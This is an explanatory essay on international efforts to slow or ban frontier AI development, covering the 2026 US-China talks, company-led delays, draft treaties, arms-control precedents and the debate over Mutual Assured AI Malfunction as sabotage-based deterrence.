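A lot of money also depends on continued progress. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest public share sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors don't seem to mind a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day it announced one, though they had fallen the week before. Investors would have more reason to object to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because it would forbid these companies to train successors to the models they sell.

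No country or institution can force the United States or China to do much, and both can veto UN Security Council action. But they can punish each other. China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, in 2025, according to figures in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Its export controls on minerals helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war. The United States can withhold chips and computing power, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

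It is doubtful that they would use this power over a treaty violation, because each has other interests to protect. Global News reports that Trump suggested his Commerce Department may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. The same concern for a trade truce could delay action against a secret Chinese training run.

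Beijing was just as careful after the American rule on renting chips took effect in November. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", VOA reports, and its commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents. Both threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, three days before the suspension was due to end. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was "having some patience" and still had many options. President Xi Jinping wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027, which gives him a reason to wait whatever he thinks of the rule.

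### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The US government's main agreement on AI safety is with American companies. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

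The accord does not limit how capable a model may be or how quickly companies may build the next one. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own.

Three days earlier, after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His reason, quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, was that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than the eight months his government's evaluators had measured in May.

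During the same visit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said technical talks had taken place but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

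Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not start major military actions by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that China's account includes Xi's call for AI to stay under human control but does not mention limits on military systems. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. If the Shenzhen agreement is real, it extends that earlier one.

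TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much a human must do, or how either side would check compliance. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and both countries could comply fully while still training models as fast as they liked.

Trump's other announcement went further in principle. He told reporters on 20 November that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two countries would negotiate them. He still opposes "globalist regulation", but he has moved from refusing joint limits to promising some. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in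 Miami.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly supported a ban on training. China's position sounds more favourable to international rules, but Xi's call for human control does not commit him to limiting Chinese laboratories. It is also easier for the country in second place to call for restraint than for the country in the lead to accept it.

### Slowing down or stopping

Many of the people who build advanced AI now want limits on it. Most recent calls from AI companies are for a slowdown, which would delay a given level of capability rather than forbid it, to give developers time to test and control each model.

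*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The employees asked for the ability to slow progress later but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, they did not ask for a pause. The statement says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

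Rival states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies. These companies have shown they can slow down a little on their own. OpenAI paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and said this hurt its competitive position.

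Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports.

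Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also wants the government to be able to halt a model that is too powerful to contain. On the same day, 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

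The main proposals differ as follows:

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Could developers still build superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Yes |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing, but companies promise controls and audits | Yes |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Using new models to build the next, for 60 to 90 days; models that are too powerful to contain | Yes, if the government does not halt it |
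| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Systems too far beyond human ability | Only within limits |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | All superintelligence | Only with broad scientific agreement and strong public support |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Only after researchers have learned to control it |

Governments would find a slowdown easier to accept than a ban, because the gain from breaking it is smaller. A country that ignored a 90-day wait would save at most 90 days on each model, but these savings can add up. If American companies waited 90 days three times and Chinese companies never did, the waits would total about nine months, longer than the American lead. American companies would lose less than nine months of progress, since their engineers could keep working without the new model's help. The potential loss may be why Amodei also supports three bills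 to tighten export controls on chips, which would protect the lead that a slowdown reduces.

A slowdown would be hard to verify, even though its demands are modest. Satellites cannot show whether a company is using its newest model to write training code for the next one. Evaluators would have to work inside the company, and the United States and China would have to trust each other's evaluators.

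David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, objects that Amodei's rules would amount to "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him and gives the usual reply, that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download and alter them. Amodei's company would benefit from rules that burden new competitors, but that benefit doesn't explain why it is delaying its own model.

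Ya Libnan reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in Congress, has called for lawmakers to "ban artificial superintelligence" without waiting until 2027, but Congress has passed none of the proposed limits. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a global pact on human control of AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and he will need American and Chinese consent.

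### How prohibition treaties have fared

CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. But governments have banned dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. It came into force in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly ran a huge weapons programme afterwards. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that Soviet officials believed the Americans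 were cheating. That mistaken belief may have helped to wreck the treaty.

Other governments could have reduced this fear by agreeing to inspections. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States later rejected a proposed system for verifying the convention because it worried about commercial secrets. AI companies would raise the same objection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has done much better. Eight members declared stockpiles totaling roughly 72,000 tonnes and destroyed all of them under international inspection. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Most of the weapons belonged to the United States and Russia, so two rival powers gave up something they had spent decades building. But gas is not very useful against trained soldiers with masks, and both countries kept their nuclear weapons.

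Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still cheated. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, then kept using chemical weapons. Britain blames Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, but Russia denies responsibility. Western countries expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, but they couldn't compel Russia to admit inspectors. The convention allows any member to demand a surprise inspection of another, yet no member is known to have done so.

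Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the penalty has depended heavily on the violator. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. Iraq and Libya broke the treaty and failed to get a bomb. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Iran's case shows that the enforcers can be unreliable too. After an opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002, UN sanctions and negotiations led to a 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually broke the limits. A state deciding whether to accept an AI ban would have to consider whether the promised benefits of complying would last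 longer than one US presidential term.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires little of the countries most like today's AI leaders. It lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons, with only a vague duty to negotiate disarmament. A ban on advanced AI would require the leading AI countries to stop developing it.

Arms control between the two nuclear superpowers is a closer comparison and gives supporters of a ban some encouragement. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, an entire class of weapons, and inspected each other's bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing a forbidden missile. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Six months later it suspended its participation,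 citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States could do little except revoke Russian inspectors' visas and withhold information.

The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked for decades because each country could count the other's missiles, and because a few hidden ones would not have upset the balance between arsenals of thousands. If a single hidden AI system could upset the balance of power, a ban on advanced AI would need much stricter verification. If dangerous capability instead builds up over several large projects, the missile treaties are a better guide than the Biological Weapons Convention.

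### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain great powers without relying on a treaty or the Security Council. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

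If one country races towards superintelligence, it may succeed and dominate its rivals, or it may lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either risk gives the rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. If every government expects sabotage, none will find it worthwhile to start such a project.

The authors describe a series of escalating attacks. A state could begin with spying and with hacking that quietly spoils a training run, then move to cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The authors think governments could already do much of this. To make deterrence more stable, they recommend that governments state clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals verify that a project is not a bid for dominance.

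This proposal addresses the weak penalty in the compliance model. A state does not need a court's permission to hack its rival, and sabotage removes the gain from violating the agreement as well as punishing the violator. Destroying the chips for a very large training run would also cost their owner billions of dollars.

But deterrence requires states to detect the same activity as a ban would, with less cooperation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the nuclear comparison fails because sabotage is much less clear and reliable than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and nobody knows which training run will be decisive. A cyberattack might also delay an AI project by only a few weeks, especially if its developers keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

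David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that governments would have to act well before a dangerous system was close to completion. If AI begins to automate AI research, the time between a clear warning and the finished system could be too short for spies to notice and leaders to respond. Forbidding work at an earlier stage gives governments more time, but it also means threatening projects that look like ordinary business.

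The threat could also make a crisis worse, a concern that Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country that expects an attack on its data centres has reasons to bury them, spread them out or strike first. Hiding the centres would make it harder for rivals to see what the country is doing, and so to decide that an attack is unnecessary.

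Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines, and that states will have a motive to sabotage each other whether or not anyone writes a doctrine. The second point is persuasive, since a government that feared a rival's superintelligence would be unlikely to ignore it. Wang now seems worried about controlling AI as well as about rivals. On 22 November he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

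Sabotage and bombing have had some success against weaker states. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its secret programme. Great powers have been more cautious with each other. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969. Both held back, even though China had at most a small nuclear arsenal. Today China has hundreds of warheads and the United States has thousands, so bombing a data centre in either country would be far more dangerous.
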